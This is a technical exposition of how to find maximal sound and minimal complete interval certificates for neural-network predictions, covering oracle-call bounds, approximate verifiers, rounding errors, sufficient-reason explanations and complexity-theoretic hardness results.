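Trying every order doesn't always find the largest sound interval. Suppose R also includes a third rectangle, [0,5] × [0,3]. This rectangle has area 15 and is now the largest sound interval, but no order of the faces produces it. If the right face goes first, it still moves to 6, which limits the top face to 2. If the top face goes first, it still moves to 4, which limits the right face to 2.

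Smaller steps can avoid this. Suppose the right and top faces take turns, moving one level each time. They reach (2, 2), then (3, 3). The right face then moves to 4, but the top face cannot, so it stays at 3. The right face stops at 5. Once the left and bottom faces have moved to 0, the box is [0,5] × [0,3]. In general, small steps can lead to any maximal sound interval, because every box between {x} and that interval is sound and the verifier will accept it. It is hard to know which steps to take, and Papamichail and colleagues prove that this is intractable for the largest sound interval.

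### Shrinking from the whole domain

The search for a complete interval starts with D, which is complete, and pulls each face inwards. A face can move to a new position if the slab beyond that position contains no input from R. Binary search works here too, because moving a face further in enlarges its slab, and if the larger slab contains no input from R, neither does the smaller one.

Each face stops at the farthest point R reaches in its direction. For the right face, the verifier checks whether R contains any input with y₁ > b, and the answer doesn't depend on where the other faces are. The order in which the faces move therefore doesn't affect the final box, which is the bounding box of R and the least complete interval.

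In the example, the right face starts at 10. The search first tries 5, which fails because the slab beyond 5 contains (6, 1), a tie and so a member of R. Positions 8, 7 and 6 then pass. The top face takes three calls to reach 4. The left and bottom faces take one call each and stay at 0, because R touches those edges of D. After nine calls the search has found [0,6] × [0,4], with area 24. Taking the faces in any other order gives the same box.

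Checking that a box is complete in general means checking up to 2n slabs, but each step of this search checks only one. The current box is already complete, so no point of R lies outside it. When a face moves inward, only the slab between its old and new positions needs checking. That slab is a box, so a verifier that accepts one box per call is enough.

The faces are independent when shrinking a complete interval, so 2n computers could search for all of them at once. This doesn't work for growing a sound interval, because the search for each face starts from the box produced by the earlier searches.

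Papamichail and colleagues call a complete interval minimal if it contains no smaller complete interval. Only the least complete interval is minimal, because every other complete interval contains it.

### The number of oracle calls

Suppose xᵢ is at level p of the k levels in its coordinate. The lower face then has p possible positions and the upper face has k − p + 1. Binary search among m positions takes at most log₂ m calls, rounded up. Neither face has more than k positions, so a pass over all the faces takes at most 2n log₂ k calls if k is a power of two. For an image with 784 pixels and 256 levels per pixel, this is 1,568 × 8 = 12,544 calls. The bound is the same for growing and shrinking, because in both cases each face ends between x and the edge of D.

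The true maximum is a little lower because the two faces of a pixel share the 256 levels. They can't both have more than 128 positions, so at least one takes no more than 7 calls. The maximum is therefore 15 calls per pixel, or 11,760 per image. A black pixel takes at most 8 calls because its lower face can't move. Moving faces one level at a time, as in the alternating search, can take 255 calls per pixel, or 199,920 per image.

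There are far fewer calls than boxes, but each call is a verification problem that may take exponential time. At one second per call, 12,544 calls take about three and a half hours. At 1,000 seconds per call, the time limit for the competition's set of 60,000 image queries, they take 145 days. The first calls of a growing search are probably easy, because most coordinates have a single value and few ReLUs can change sign. A shrinking search lacks these easy first calls, because even the thinnest slab covers the full range of every other coordinate.

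### Saving calls with counterexamples

When a box fails, the verifier can supply a counterexample, which the search can use to skip some calls. In a growing search, the face under test must stop short of the counterexample. In the table above, the verifier rejected [1,8] × [1,1] because of (8, 1). Finding (7, 1) instead would also have ruled out position 7 and saved the next call. The search can also keep a list of counterexamples and reject any later box that contains one.

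In a shrinking search, a counterexample is a member of R, so no face can exclude it. A single counterexample can narrow the search for up to n faces, one in each coordinate. Ordinary data can also narrow the search before the first call to the verifier. Running the network on a collection of images shows which ones have the same predicted label as x, and every complete interval must contain the bounding box of those images.

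### Continuous inputs

If the coordinates can take any real value, binary search has to stop at some precision δ. On a range of length 10 with δ = 0.001, it takes 14 calls per face. A growing search still returns a sound interval, and no sound interval containing it extends more than δ beyond any of its faces. The proof is the same as before, with a step of δ in place of one level. A shrinking search leaves each face at most δ outside its ideal position.

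A verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming can avoid this imprecision. Its constraints already describe the inputs in R, so the solver can find the exact position of the upper face by maximizing yᵢ over R, instead of checking whether R extends beyond a given position. The search then needs only one optimization for each of the 2n faces, though each may take much longer than a yes-or-no call. For a growing search, the solver minimizes yᵢ over the counterexamples beyond the current face.

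The opposite mismatch occurs when the data lie on a grid but the verifier treats them as continuous. The verifier may then reject a box because of a counterexample with a brightness of 100.5, which no image in the domain has. The box the search returns is still sound, but there may be a larger box whose grid points all have the right label.

### Sufficient reasons and inflated explanations

Research on explaining predictions uses the same one-pass method at a coarser scale to find sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values, when fixed, guarantee the prediction, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* calls this an "abductive explanation".

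A sufficient reason corresponds to a sound interval in which every range is either a single value or the full range of its coordinate. To find one, a program starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. Each time, it uses the verifier to check whether the prediction is still certain, and fixes the feature again if it is not. This takes n calls, or 784 for the image. None of the features left fixed can be freed without losing that certainty, because freeing each one already made the prediction uncertain when fewer features were free, and freeing more features cannot make it certain again.

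The paper's main example grades a student on a quiz Q, an exam E, homework H and an optional research project P, each with a mark from 0 to 10. (The letters E and P replace the paper's own.) The final score is

S = max(0.3Q + 0.6E + 0.1H, P),

and the grade is B if S is at least 7 and below 9, and A if it is 9 or more. One student has Q = 5, E = 10, H = 5 and P = 8, which gives a score of 8 and a B.

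The program cannot free the quiz mark, because Q = 10 would raise the score to 9.5. It can free the exam mark, because with Q = 5 and H = 5 the weighted sum is at most 8, and the project keeps the score at 8 even if the exam mark is low. It can also free the homework mark, since the sum is then at most 8.5. It cannot free the project mark, because P = 10 would earn an A. The sufficient reason is therefore Q = 5 and P = 8.

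An inflated explanation widens these two values into ranges, which is the growing search again. The algorithm in *Delivering Inflated Explanations* first checks whether a mark can go all the way to the end of its domain. If not, it moves outwards in steps of a chosen size, or uses binary search when the domain is bounded. With steps of 0.2, the quiz mark can rise to 6.6, because at 6.8 a perfect exam and perfect homework would bring the score to 9.04. It can fall to 0, because the project alone secures a B. The project mark can range from 7 to 8.8. The student is thus certain of a B if Q is in [0, 6.6] and P is in [7, 8.8], whatever the other marks. (The paper also gives the quiz range as [3.4, 6.6] in one place, but that range is not maximal, since lower quiz marks leave the grade unchanged.)

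The paper mentions that the algorithm could start from all the features instead of a sufficient reason. In this example, that changes the result. If the quiz mark grows first while the homework mark is still fixed at 5, it can rise to 8.2. The exam mark can then take any value, but the homework mark can rise only to 5.2. Both boxes are maximal on the grid with steps of 0.2:

| Starting point | Quiz | Exam | Homework | Project | Volume |
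|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sufficient reason | [0, 6.6] | [0, 10] | [0, 10] | [7, 8.8] | 1,188 |
| all features | [0, 8.2] | [0, 10] | [0, 5.2] | [7, 8.8] | 768 |

Starting from a sufficient reason gives an explanation that mentions only two marks, which makes it easier to read. Here it also gives the bigger box, but this isn't guaranteed in other cases.

The step size matters in this example because an A begins at exactly 9. The project mark could be 8.9 or 8.99 without changing the grade, so over the real numbers there is no largest closed range. This problem does not arise for perceptrons if ties count as members of R.

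For models built from decision trees, the trees' thresholds determine the levels of the grid. Each tree compares a feature with a finite number of thresholds, so it treats any two values between the same neighbouring thresholds identically. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* uses this fact in its experiments on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. The forests had 100 trees each, and the 38 datasets had between 4 and 64 features. Computing an inflated explanation took 7.11 seconds on average, and the slowest dataset averaged 144.48 seconds. Inflation widened the ranges in all but three datasets. For handwritten digits described by 16 features, a sufficient reason took 1.07 seconds on average and an inflated explanation took 12.50 seconds. These times do not apply to neural networks, which need a different kind of verifier.

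### Searching with an approximate verifier

When an approximate verifier returns "unknown" or an exact one runs out of time, the safe response is to treat the box as rejected. The search then keeps only boxes that the verifier has proved sound or complete, so the final certificate is valid. But the sound interval may not be maximal, and the complete interval may not be the least.

The loss can be large even for a tiny network. If interval bound propagation replaces the exact verifier for the three-ReLU network that produces the L-shaped region, growing in the order right, top, left, bottom gives [1,2] × [0,3], with area 3 instead of 12. The left face stays at 1, and the right face stops at 2 because, when it is at b, the method can guarantee only that the score is at least 2 − b.

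Shrinking gives [0,7] × [0,10], with area 70 instead of 24. For the slab with y₁ between 8 and 10, the method finds that the score is at most −2, which proves that the slab is free of R. Starting the slab at 7 raises the upper bound to 0, which allows a tie, so the right face stays at 7. The top face stays at 10 because even on the edge of D where y₂ = 10, the method's upper bound on the score is 10, although the true score there is at most −6.

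In interval bound propagation, a smaller box produces narrower ranges at every step, so if the method proves that a box is sound, it can also prove this for every box inside it. The proof of maximality therefore still works with "provably sound" in place of "sound", and one pass ends at a box that is maximal among those the method can prove sound.

Tighter methods can lack this property. Consider a network with one input y between −4 and 3, for which the score of the predicted label, measured against a rival at 0, is

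s(y) = 1 + ReLU(y) − y/10.

The score is never below 1, so all of D is sound. Suppose a verifier bounds the ReLU from below with the line 0 or the line y, picking whichever leaves less area between the line and the ReLU over the box. On [−4, 3] it picks 0, which gives a lower bound on the score of 1 − y/10. This is at least 0.7 on the box, so the proof succeeds. On the smaller box [−2, 3] it picks y, and the bound becomes 1 + 0.9y. This falls to −0.8 at y = −2, so the verifier returns "unknown".

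This can make binary search stop too early. If x = 0 and the upper face has already moved to 3, a search over whole numbers first tries −2 for the lower face and gets "unknown". It then tries −1, where the bound is 0.1, and stops with [−1, 3], although the same verifier could have proved the whole domain sound. Checking the end of the domain first, as *Delivering Inflated Explanations* does, would have avoided this mistake, but it would not help if the provable positions lay in the middle. Time limits can have the same effect, because a solver may finish on a large box and time out on a smaller one inside it.

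Using several methods in turn can limit the damage. The program first runs the network on a few inputs from the new part of the box, since a single counterexample makes a verifier unnecessary. It then tries an approximate verifier, and calls an exact one only if the answer is "unknown". If no exact verifier is fast enough, a second pass can still improve a complete interval. Once some faces have moved in, the strips left to check are smaller, so an approximate verifier may rule out a strip that it could not before. A second pass does not help a growing search with consistent verdicts, because the boxes it would have to prove are larger than those that failed.

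### Rounding

Maximal sound intervals are especially vulnerable to rounding in the program that runs the network, even if an exact verifier has checked them. The growing search pushes each face outwards until it reaches either the edge of D or an input where two scores tie, and at a tie even a tiny rounding error can change the label. The least complete interval is similarly vulnerable because it touches R on every face, so rounding may cause the program to give an input just outside it the same label as x.

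*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) presents attacks that exploit rounding errors to defeat robustness certificates, including those for linear classifiers, which are exact in theory. In the weaker of its two threat models, the attacks succeeded in more than 50 percent of cases on random linear classifiers. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they succeeded in up to 23 percent of cases against a linear support vector machine and up to 15 percent against a neural network. Szász and colleagues built networks to change labels in a particular computing environment and found that leading verifiers failed to bound the outputs of the deployed networks correctly.

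Rounding errors can make the verifier itself unsound. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot describe a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of most leading verifiers and their floating-point implementations. For example, a bound that should be −10⁻¹⁷ might be computed as 0, and the search would then accept a box it should have rejected.

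A safety margin ε offers some protection. For a sound interval, the verifier can check that the predicted label's score exceeds every other label's by at least ε throughout the box. For a complete interval, it can check that the label's score is more than ε below some other label's at every point outside the box. In the L-shaped example, a margin of 0.1 shrinks the largest sound interval to [0, 5.9] × [0, 1.9], with area 11.21, and expands the smallest complete interval to [0, 6.1] × [0, 4.1], with area 25.01. Both search algorithms work as before, because the margin only replaces R with a slightly smaller region for sound intervals and a slightly larger one for complete intervals.

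But the margin has to exceed the total rounding error, which can be hard to bound. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* exploited errors ranging from 10⁻¹³ to 10³, so no small fixed margin is safe for every network. To address this, the paper proposes bounded interval arithmetic, in which each computed value comes with limits on its error.

Another option is to verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) uses SoftSign to show why the code matters. SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), is a common replacement for sigmoids (S-shaped functions) and takes less computation. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Computing its range from the two ends of an interval is therefore correct in exact arithmetic,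 but a verifier that does this can miss values that the program produces.

General software verifiers account for such effects because they analyse programs using the computer's own arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts in 11 percent of cases and incorrect ones in 3 percent, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. An incorrect verdict is worse for the search than "unknown", because a false proof of soundness can put a counterexample inside the box, and every later step of a growing search would keep it there.

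## Why the smallest complete interval is easy and the largest sound interval is hard

Sound and complete intervals are equally hard to check, and one pass over the faces finds a maximal sound interval or a minimal complete one within the same number of oracle calls. The problems differ only when the goal is to find the best interval by size. There is only one minimal complete interval, so it is also the smallest, but the maximal sound interval found by a pass may be much smaller than the largest one.

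### Intersections and joins

The smallest complete interval is easier to find than the largest sound one because the intersection of two complete intervals is always complete, while the join of two sound intervals need not be sound. If neither of two complete intervals contains the other, their intersection is smaller than both, so neither is minimal.

In the L-shaped example, D is [0,10] × [0,10] and R consists of the rectangles [0,6] × [0,2] and [0,2] × [0,4]. The boxes [0,7] × [0,4] and [0,6] × [0,9] are complete, with areas 28 and 54. Their intersection, [0,6] × [0,4], has area 24. It is also complete, and every other complete interval contains it. It is therefore the best complete interval by any measure that never decreases when a box grows, such as the sum of the side lengths or the length of the longest side.

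The maximal sound intervals are the two rectangles that make up R. The wide one has the larger area, but the tall one extends further in the second coordinate. Finding the best sound interval therefore requires choosing a measure and then comparing candidates.

In terms of faces, completeness amounts to 2n separate conditions, one for each face, while soundness is a joint condition on all of them.

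The same difference holds for convex sets in general, not only boxes, and it doesn't depend on neural networks. The intersection of convex sets is convex, so there is a smallest convex set containing the L, but the L contains many maximal convex sets.

*ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for explaining classifiers, uses decision trees in which an input of n + p ones has exactly two irreducible explanations. One fixes the first n features and the other fixes the last p, and either is enough to guarantee the prediction. With n = 3 and p = 5, the first explanation gives a sound interval with 2⁵ = 32 inputs and the second gives one with 2³ = 8. Their join is the whole domain of 256 inputs, which is not sound. The paper uses trees of this kind to prove that no formula in a logic called FOIL picks out the minimum explanations of every decision tree.

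The competition also affects trained networks. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) notes that relaxing intervals in a certain order strictly favours some directions over others. In its tests on a heart attack model, two-dimensional views of the interval explanations were rectangles, lines or single points. The paper attributes this to the limited expressiveness of intervals, but it also strictly limited the number of attempts to relax them, which may have kept some boxes small.

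### A region with a hidden point

To prove that a search must be long, it is not enough to have many competing candidates; we need a region in which each oracle call eliminates very few of them.

Let every coordinate be 0 or 1, let n be even, and let x be the all-zero input. An interval around x fixes some coordinates at 0 and lets the others take either value. If m coordinates are free, the interval contains 2ᵐ inputs, which we take as its volume.

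Let R contain every input with fewer than n/2 ones. R may also contain one extra input h with exactly n/2 ones. The search program doesn't know whether h exists or where its ones are, and there are C(n, n/2) possibilities. The verifier answers as follows:

| Free coordinates in the box | Verdict | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than n/2 | sound | none |
| exactly n/2 | sound only if h has its ones in exactly these coordinates | the input with ones in all of them |
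| more than n/2 | not sound | the input with ones in all of them |

Boxes with fewer or more than n/2 free coordinates get the same answer whether or not h exists, so asking about them is useless. A box with exactly n/2 free coordinates tests one candidate for h. (If a larger box failed because of a different counterexample, one with n/2 ones, that would also eliminate only one candidate.)

Suppose the verifier has rejected every candidate but one. If the last candidate is h, the largest sound interval has n/2 free coordinates. If h doesn't exist, the largest has n/2 − 1 free coordinates and half the volume. Only another call can distinguish the two cases, so an algorithm that always finds the largest sound interval needs C(n, n/2) calls in the worst case. This is 184,756 for n = 20 and a 235-digit number for n = 784.

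Choosing boxes at random doesn't help much. When n = 20 and h is equally likely to be any of the candidates, 1,000 calls have about a 0.5 percent chance of finding it.

The other searches are still short on the same region. With 20 coordinates, one pass takes 20 calls and returns a maximal sound interval with 9 free coordinates, or 10 if it happens to reach h. Another 20 calls are enough to find the least complete interval, which is the whole domain because, for each coordinate, R contains an input whose only 1 is at that coordinate.

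The problem is still hard with real-valued inputs. Let D be [0,2]ⁿ and x = 0, and count the coordinates greater than 1 instead of the ones. R contains every input with fewer than n/2 such coordinates. It may also contain the inputs whose coordinates greater than 1 are exactly those in one hidden set of size n/2. The largest sound interval has volume 2^(n/2) if the hidden set exists and half that if it doesn't. Each call still tests at most one candidate for the hidden set.

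### Approximate answers

In the region above, one pass always finds an interval with at least half the largest volume, which might be good enough. If the hidden part is larger, this guarantee no longer holds.

Take 100 binary coordinates and choose 50 of them at random as a hidden set H. Let R contain every input with fewer than 25 ones, together with every input whose ones all lie in H. Any interval that frees 24 coordinates and fixes the rest at 0 is sound, but the largest sound interval frees all 50 coordinates in H and is 2²⁶ (about 67 million) times as large.

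A box with 25 or more free coordinates is sound only if all of those coordinates belong to H. The first belongs to H with probability ½, and each later one with probability below ½, given that the earlier ones do. The box is therefore sound with probability at most 2⁻²⁵. If it isn't sound, the verifier can return the input with ones in all the free coordinates, which reveals only that they don't all belong to H. A million calls to the verifier thus have at most a 3 percent chance of finding a sound box this large.

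### What the lower bound rules out

A very small network produces the region with the single hidden point. Let H now be the set of coordinates in which h has ones, and give the predicted label the score

s(y) = n/2 − ½ − Σᵢ yᵢ + ReLU( Σ_{i∈H} yᵢ − Σ_{i∉H} yᵢ − n/2 + 1 ),

with a constant score of 0 for the other label. On binary inputs, the ReLU outputs 1 at h and 0 everywhere else. The plain sum can pass through a second ReLU unchanged, because it is never negative, so one hidden layer with two ReLUs is enough.

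Each call to an exact verifier is fast on this network, since there are only four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The difficulty comes entirely from the number of calls needed. Papamichail and colleagues similarly claim that no oracle-based algorithm can find a volume-optimal certificate, even if the oracle's running time is ignored. Their proof may use a different construction, but the hidden point is enough to prove a similar result for algorithms limited to polynomially many calls.

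The bound also applies if the program can query boxes that do not contain x, and can check whether a box contains members of R as well as counterexamples. Each answer still depends on at most one candidate for h, so the verifier for complete intervals does not help find the largest sound interval.

But the bound applies only to programs that learn about the network by asking about boxes. Anyone who reads the weights of this network can find h immediately. A verifier that accepts linear constraints can also find it in one call, by searching R for an input with at least n/2 ones. We need a different argument to rule out efficient searches that aren't limited to asking about boxes.

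### A question with two quantifiers

To decide whether there is a sound interval of volume at least V, we must decide whether there is a box of at least that volume in which every input has the same prediction as x. This problem combines "there is" with "for every", whereas searching for a counterexample involves only "there is" and checking soundness involves only "for every".

On binary inputs, this is the problem of finding a minimum sufficient reason. A sufficient reason that fixes m features corresponds to a sound interval with 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ inputs, so fixing as few features as possible maximizes the volume. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study the decision version, which asks whether an input has a sufficient reason with at most k fixed features. They prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for multilayer perceptrons with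 ReLUs. (They allow a sufficient reason to fix more features than it needs to, which does not affect the minimum.)

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if an oracle for NP were available. The box itself serves as a short proof of a "yes" answer, and one oracle call confirms that the box is sound. The problem is therefore in Σ₂ᵖ, but it is more difficult to show that it is as hard as any other problem in the class.

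The hardness proof starts from a problem about logical formulas that Umans had shown to be Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The formula φ joins several terms with "or", and each term joins variables or their negations with "and". The problem is to decide whether satisfying at most k of the conditions in the last term is enough to make φ true, whatever values the other variables take.

On binary inputs, ReLUs can compute any such formula. ReLU(1 − a) computes "not a", ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and combining them gives "or". Building a network for φ and choosing an x that satisfies the last term does not work, because a sufficient reason might fix a variable outside that term. For example, if φ = ¬c ∨ (a ∧ b), k = 1, and x has a = b = 1 and c = 0, then fixing c alone makes φ true, even though c is not in the last term. Fixing only a or only b does not.

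The remedy is to make k + 1 copies of every variable outside the last term and require φ to hold for each copy. In the example, the new formula is

(¬c₁ ∨ (a ∧ b)) ∧ (¬c₂ ∨ (a ∧ b)).

Fixing c₁ is no longer enough, because c₂ can still be 1. In general, a sufficient reason with at most k features leaves at least one set of copies entirely free. For that set, the conditions from the last term must make φ true on their own, which is the requirement in the original question.

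### What an NP oracle can and cannot do

An algorithm that found the largest sound interval could answer the question about V by comparing volumes. If it ran in polynomial time and used an oracle for NP problems, including problems about the weights, then every problem in Σ₂ᵖ would have such an algorithm. Reversing the final answer would solve the complementary problems, which make up the class Π₂ᵖ, so Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ would be equal.

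That would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level. The hierarchy is a series of classes whose problems alternate more and more often between "there is" and "for every". Most complexity theorists believe that it doesn't collapse, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no program can find the largest sound interval with a polynomial number of calls.

The hidden point and Σ₂ᵖ-completeness therefore support different conclusions:

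| | Hidden point | Σ₂ᵖ-completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the program may ask | whether a box contains an input with, or without, the prediction | any question in NP |
| May the program read the weights? | no | yes |
| Unproven assumption | none | the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse |
| If P = NP | the bound still holds | the problem takes polynomial time |

In their companion paper, Papamichail and colleagues cite "recent intractability results" that rule out finding volume-optimal certificates in reasonable time, and present the limit on oracle-based algorithms as a separate result of their own.

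The corresponding question for complete intervals is "Is there a complete interval of volume at most V?" One of the two quantifiers is unnecessary here because every complete interval contains the least complete interval, so the answer is "no" exactly when that interval has volume above V. A short proof of "no" is a list of at most 2n members of R whose bounding box has volume above V. The question is therefore in coNP, and one call to an NP oracle can answer it.

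Finding the volume of the least complete interval is also coNP-hard. The earlier hardness proof for the complete check adds a coordinate t between 0 and 1 to a network with score s. The least complete interval then fills half the domain if s is negative everywhere, and the whole domain otherwise. Finding its volume therefore settles whether s is negative everywhere, which is a coNP-complete question.

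### Simpler classifiers

Barceló and colleagues compare three types of classifier with binary inputs. Their perceptrons have no hidden layers and compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. A free binary decision diagram generalizes a decision tree and never tests a feature twice along a path.

| Classifier | Checking a sufficient reason | Deciding whether one with at most k features exists |
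|---|---|---|
| perceptron | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| free binary decision diagram | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| multilayer perceptron | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The check is fast for decision diagrams, and all the difficulty comes from choosing the features. With multilayer perceptrons, the check is hard too, and the optimization problem moves up one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

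For a perceptron, the largest sound interval is easy to find even when there are several maximal ones. Suppose the score exceeds the threshold by 5, and freeing each of four binary features could lower it by 1, 2, 2 and 5. Freeing the first three could lower the score by 5 in total, leaving it equal to the threshold, so the box is sound and contains 8 inputs. Freeing only the fourth could also lower the score by 5, but that box contains only 2 inputs. Both boxes are maximal. Because the reductions add up, a program that frees the features with the smallest reductions first always finds the largest sound interval. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of freeing one feature can depend on which others are free, so this rule no longer works.

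The check can also be harder while the search is easier. A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the prediction for every input, not just for one x. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that checking a global sufficient reason is coNP-hard even for a perceptron.

The intersection of two global sufficient reasons S and T is also a global sufficient reason. If two inputs y and z agree on the features in S ∩ T, some input w agrees with y on S and with z on T, so all three have the same prediction. There is therefore a least global sufficient reason, just as there is a least complete interval. Finding this least reason takes n oracle calls, each to check whether changing one feature can ever change the prediction.

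### Proving that a box is the best

We can quickly verify that a complete interval is the smallest possible. A completeness check shows that the box is large enough, and a member of R on each face shows that no face can move inwards. The second step needs at most 2n inputs, and fewer if one input lies on several faces. In the L-shaped example, two are enough. The input (6, 0) lies on the right and bottom faces of [0,6] × [0,4], and (0, 4) lies on the left and top faces. Running the network on both confirms that they belong to R.

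A similar proof shows that a sound interval is maximal. It requires checking that the interval is sound and finding a counterexample just beyond each face that could still move outward. This does not rule out other maximal intervals that are larger.

The stronger claim has a short proof for the L-shaped region. Suppose the coordinates take whole values from 0 to 10 and x is (1, 1). The network assigns the other label to (7, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3), so a sound interval around x must avoid all three. The first two points limit the interval to 6 on the right and 4 at the top. The third means it can extend past 2 in only one of these directions. The interval therefore fits inside either [0,6] × [0,2], which has area 12, or [0,2] × [0,4], which has area 8, so no sound interval is larger than [0,6] × [0,2].

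In higher dimensions, such a list can be very long. For the binary region without the hidden point, a proof that no sound interval has n/2 free coordinates must list a counterexample from each of the C(n, n/2) boxes of that size. The only counterexample in each box is the input with ones in all the free coordinates, and this input is different for every box. With n = 20, the list needs 184,756 entries. The least complete interval for the same region needs at most 20 members of R as evidence, because its lower faces already contain x.

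Other forms of proof can be shorter. For the small network above, a few lines of algebra are enough. But no known form of proof is always short for the largest sound interval, and Σ₂ᵖ-completeness suggests that none exists, even if the checker has an NP oracle. If every true statement of the form "no sound interval has volume V or more" had a short proof that could be checked with an NP oracle, Π₂ᵖ would lie inside Σ₂ᵖ, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

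### Bounding boxes and maximum boxes

The same contrast occurs with ordinary lists of points, where there is no network to verify. One can find the bounding box of a list in a single pass.

*The Maximum Box Problem and its Application to Data Analysis* (2002) studies the inner counterpart, which is to find a box that contains as many of the given positive points as possible and none of the negative ones. The problem is solvable in polynomial time for any fixed number of dimensions but is NP-complete in general. The paper gives a branch-and-bound algorithm and tests it on nine data sets.

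A reduction from the maximum independent set problem explains the hardness. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and finding the largest one in a graph is NP-hard. The reduction uses one coordinate for each vertex. Each vertex has a positive point, with a one in that vertex's coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Each edge has a negative point, with ones in the coordinates of its two ends and zeros elsewhere. Any box that contains the positive points for u and v also contains the point with ones at both, since that point is a corner of their join. If there is an edge between u and v, that point is negative. The vertices whose positive points lie in an admissible box therefore form an independent set.

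The same idea shows that the largest sound interval can be hard to find even when every check is trivial. Give the predicted label the score

s(y) = ½ − Σ ReLU(y_u + y_v − 1),

where the sum runs over the edges of the graph and the rival label again scores 0. On binary inputs, the score is positive exactly when the ones form an independent set. A box around x = 0 is sound exactly when its free coordinates form an independent set, which one run of the network at the upper corner can confirm. The largest sound interval is then the largest independent set. A program can learn the whole graph by testing each pair of vertices once, but it still has to solve an NP-hard problem to choose the box.

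The order of the faces can greatly affect the size of the box that the growing search returns. Suppose the graph is a star, with one central vertex joined to 20 others. If the search frees the central coordinate first, it cannot free any others and returns a box with 2 inputs. If it starts with any other coordinate, it frees all 20 outer ones and returns a box with 1,048,576 inputs.

Maximum boxes also suggest an exact method for finding the largest sound interval. The program keeps a list of counterexamples, finds the largest box around x that avoids them all, and submits it to the verifier. If the box passes, it is the largest sound interval, because every sound interval avoids the listed points. If it fails, the verifier returns another counterexample to add to the list. On a finite grid, this always ends with the right answer. But each round requires solving an NP-hard maximum box problem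 and a verification problem, and on the binary region without a hidden point, the method needs more than 184,756 rounds when n = 20.

### How easy the easy problem is

The smallest complete interval is easy to find only if we count oracle calls and ignore the time each one takes. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding it, or for finding any maximal sound interval, would imply that P = NP. Finding a maximal sound interval would also decide whether the whole domain D is sound, because if D is sound, it is the only maximal sound interval.

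These results concern the worst case, and the networks in the hardness proofs have carefully chosen weights. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that slight random changes to the weights do not remove the difficult cases for exact verifiers. In his model, every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise, and the result is clipped to the range from −2 to 2 and rounded.

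Soltanalian proves that no exact verifier runs in expected time polynomial in the network's size, the number of bits and the inverse of the noise level for every starting network to whose weights noise is added. The proof assumes the standard conjecture that some NP problems have no efficient randomized algorithm. The result already holds for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs per hidden unit, with noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005). It does not rule out fast verification of trained networks, whose weights are not worst-case choices, with or without added noise.

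## Sizes and shapes for which the best sound interval can be found

The largest sound interval by volume is hard to find, but finding the best interval is easy if the search only has to test one interval of each size. This is the case when the intervals are symmetric, and also for some measures of size other than volume. For a linear classifier, a formula gives even the largest interval by volume.

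### Symmetric intervals

A symmetric interval extends the same distance r from x in every coordinate, or to the edge of D if that is closer. Of any two symmetric intervals, the one with the larger r contains the other. Among them there is exactly one largest sound interval and exactly one smallest complete interval.

The largest sound r is the distance from x to the nearest input with another prediction, where distance means the largest change in any single coordinate. On a grid, the largest sound r is one level less than this distance. The smallest complete r is the distance to the farthest input with the same prediction. The distance to the nearest input with another prediction is a standard quantity in robustness research. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) calls it the minimum adversarial distortion and notes that it is the largest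 possible robustness certificate.

On a grid with k levels, r can take at most k values, so binary search finds each of the two values of r in about log₂ k steps. This is consistent with the logarithmic algorithms that Papamichail and colleagues report. For an image with 256 levels per pixel, binary search finds the largest sound r in 8 calls, whereas a pass over all the faces can take thousands.

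For the L-shaped region ([0,6] × [0,2]) ∪ ([0,2] × [0,4]) and x = (1, 1), with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 10, the two searches go as follows:

| Check | r | Box | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 5 | [0,6] × [0,6] | fails at (6, 6) |
| sound | 2 | [0,3] × [0,3] | fails at (3, 3) |
| sound | 1 | [0,2] × [0,2] | sound |
| complete | 4 | [0,5] × [0,5] | fails at (6, 1) |
| complete | 7 | [0,8] × [0,8] | complete |
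| complete | 6 | [0,7] × [0,7] | complete |
| complete | 5 | [0,6] × [0,6] | complete |

The best symmetric intervals have r = 1 and r = 5, with areas 4 and 36. Without the symmetry requirement, the areas are 12 and 24.

The loss can be far greater in high dimensions, because one sensitive coordinate limits the symmetric interval's width in every coordinate. Suppose D is [0,1]⁷⁸⁴, every coordinate of x is 0.5, and the prediction changes only when the first coordinate exceeds 0.51. The largest sound interval has volume 0.51. The largest symmetric one has r = 0.01, so every side has length 0.02 and the volume is about 10⁻¹³³².

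Symmetry saves fewer calls for complete intervals. Each value of r requires checking up to 2n slabs, so if the oracle accepts one box at a time, 8 steps on a 784-pixel image can take 12,544 calls. The same bound applies to finding the least complete interval, which is never larger than the smallest symmetric one. The smallest complete r is the largest distance from x to a face of the least complete interval. In the example, the faces of [0,6] × [0,4] lie at distances 1, 5, 1 and 3 from x, so r is 5.

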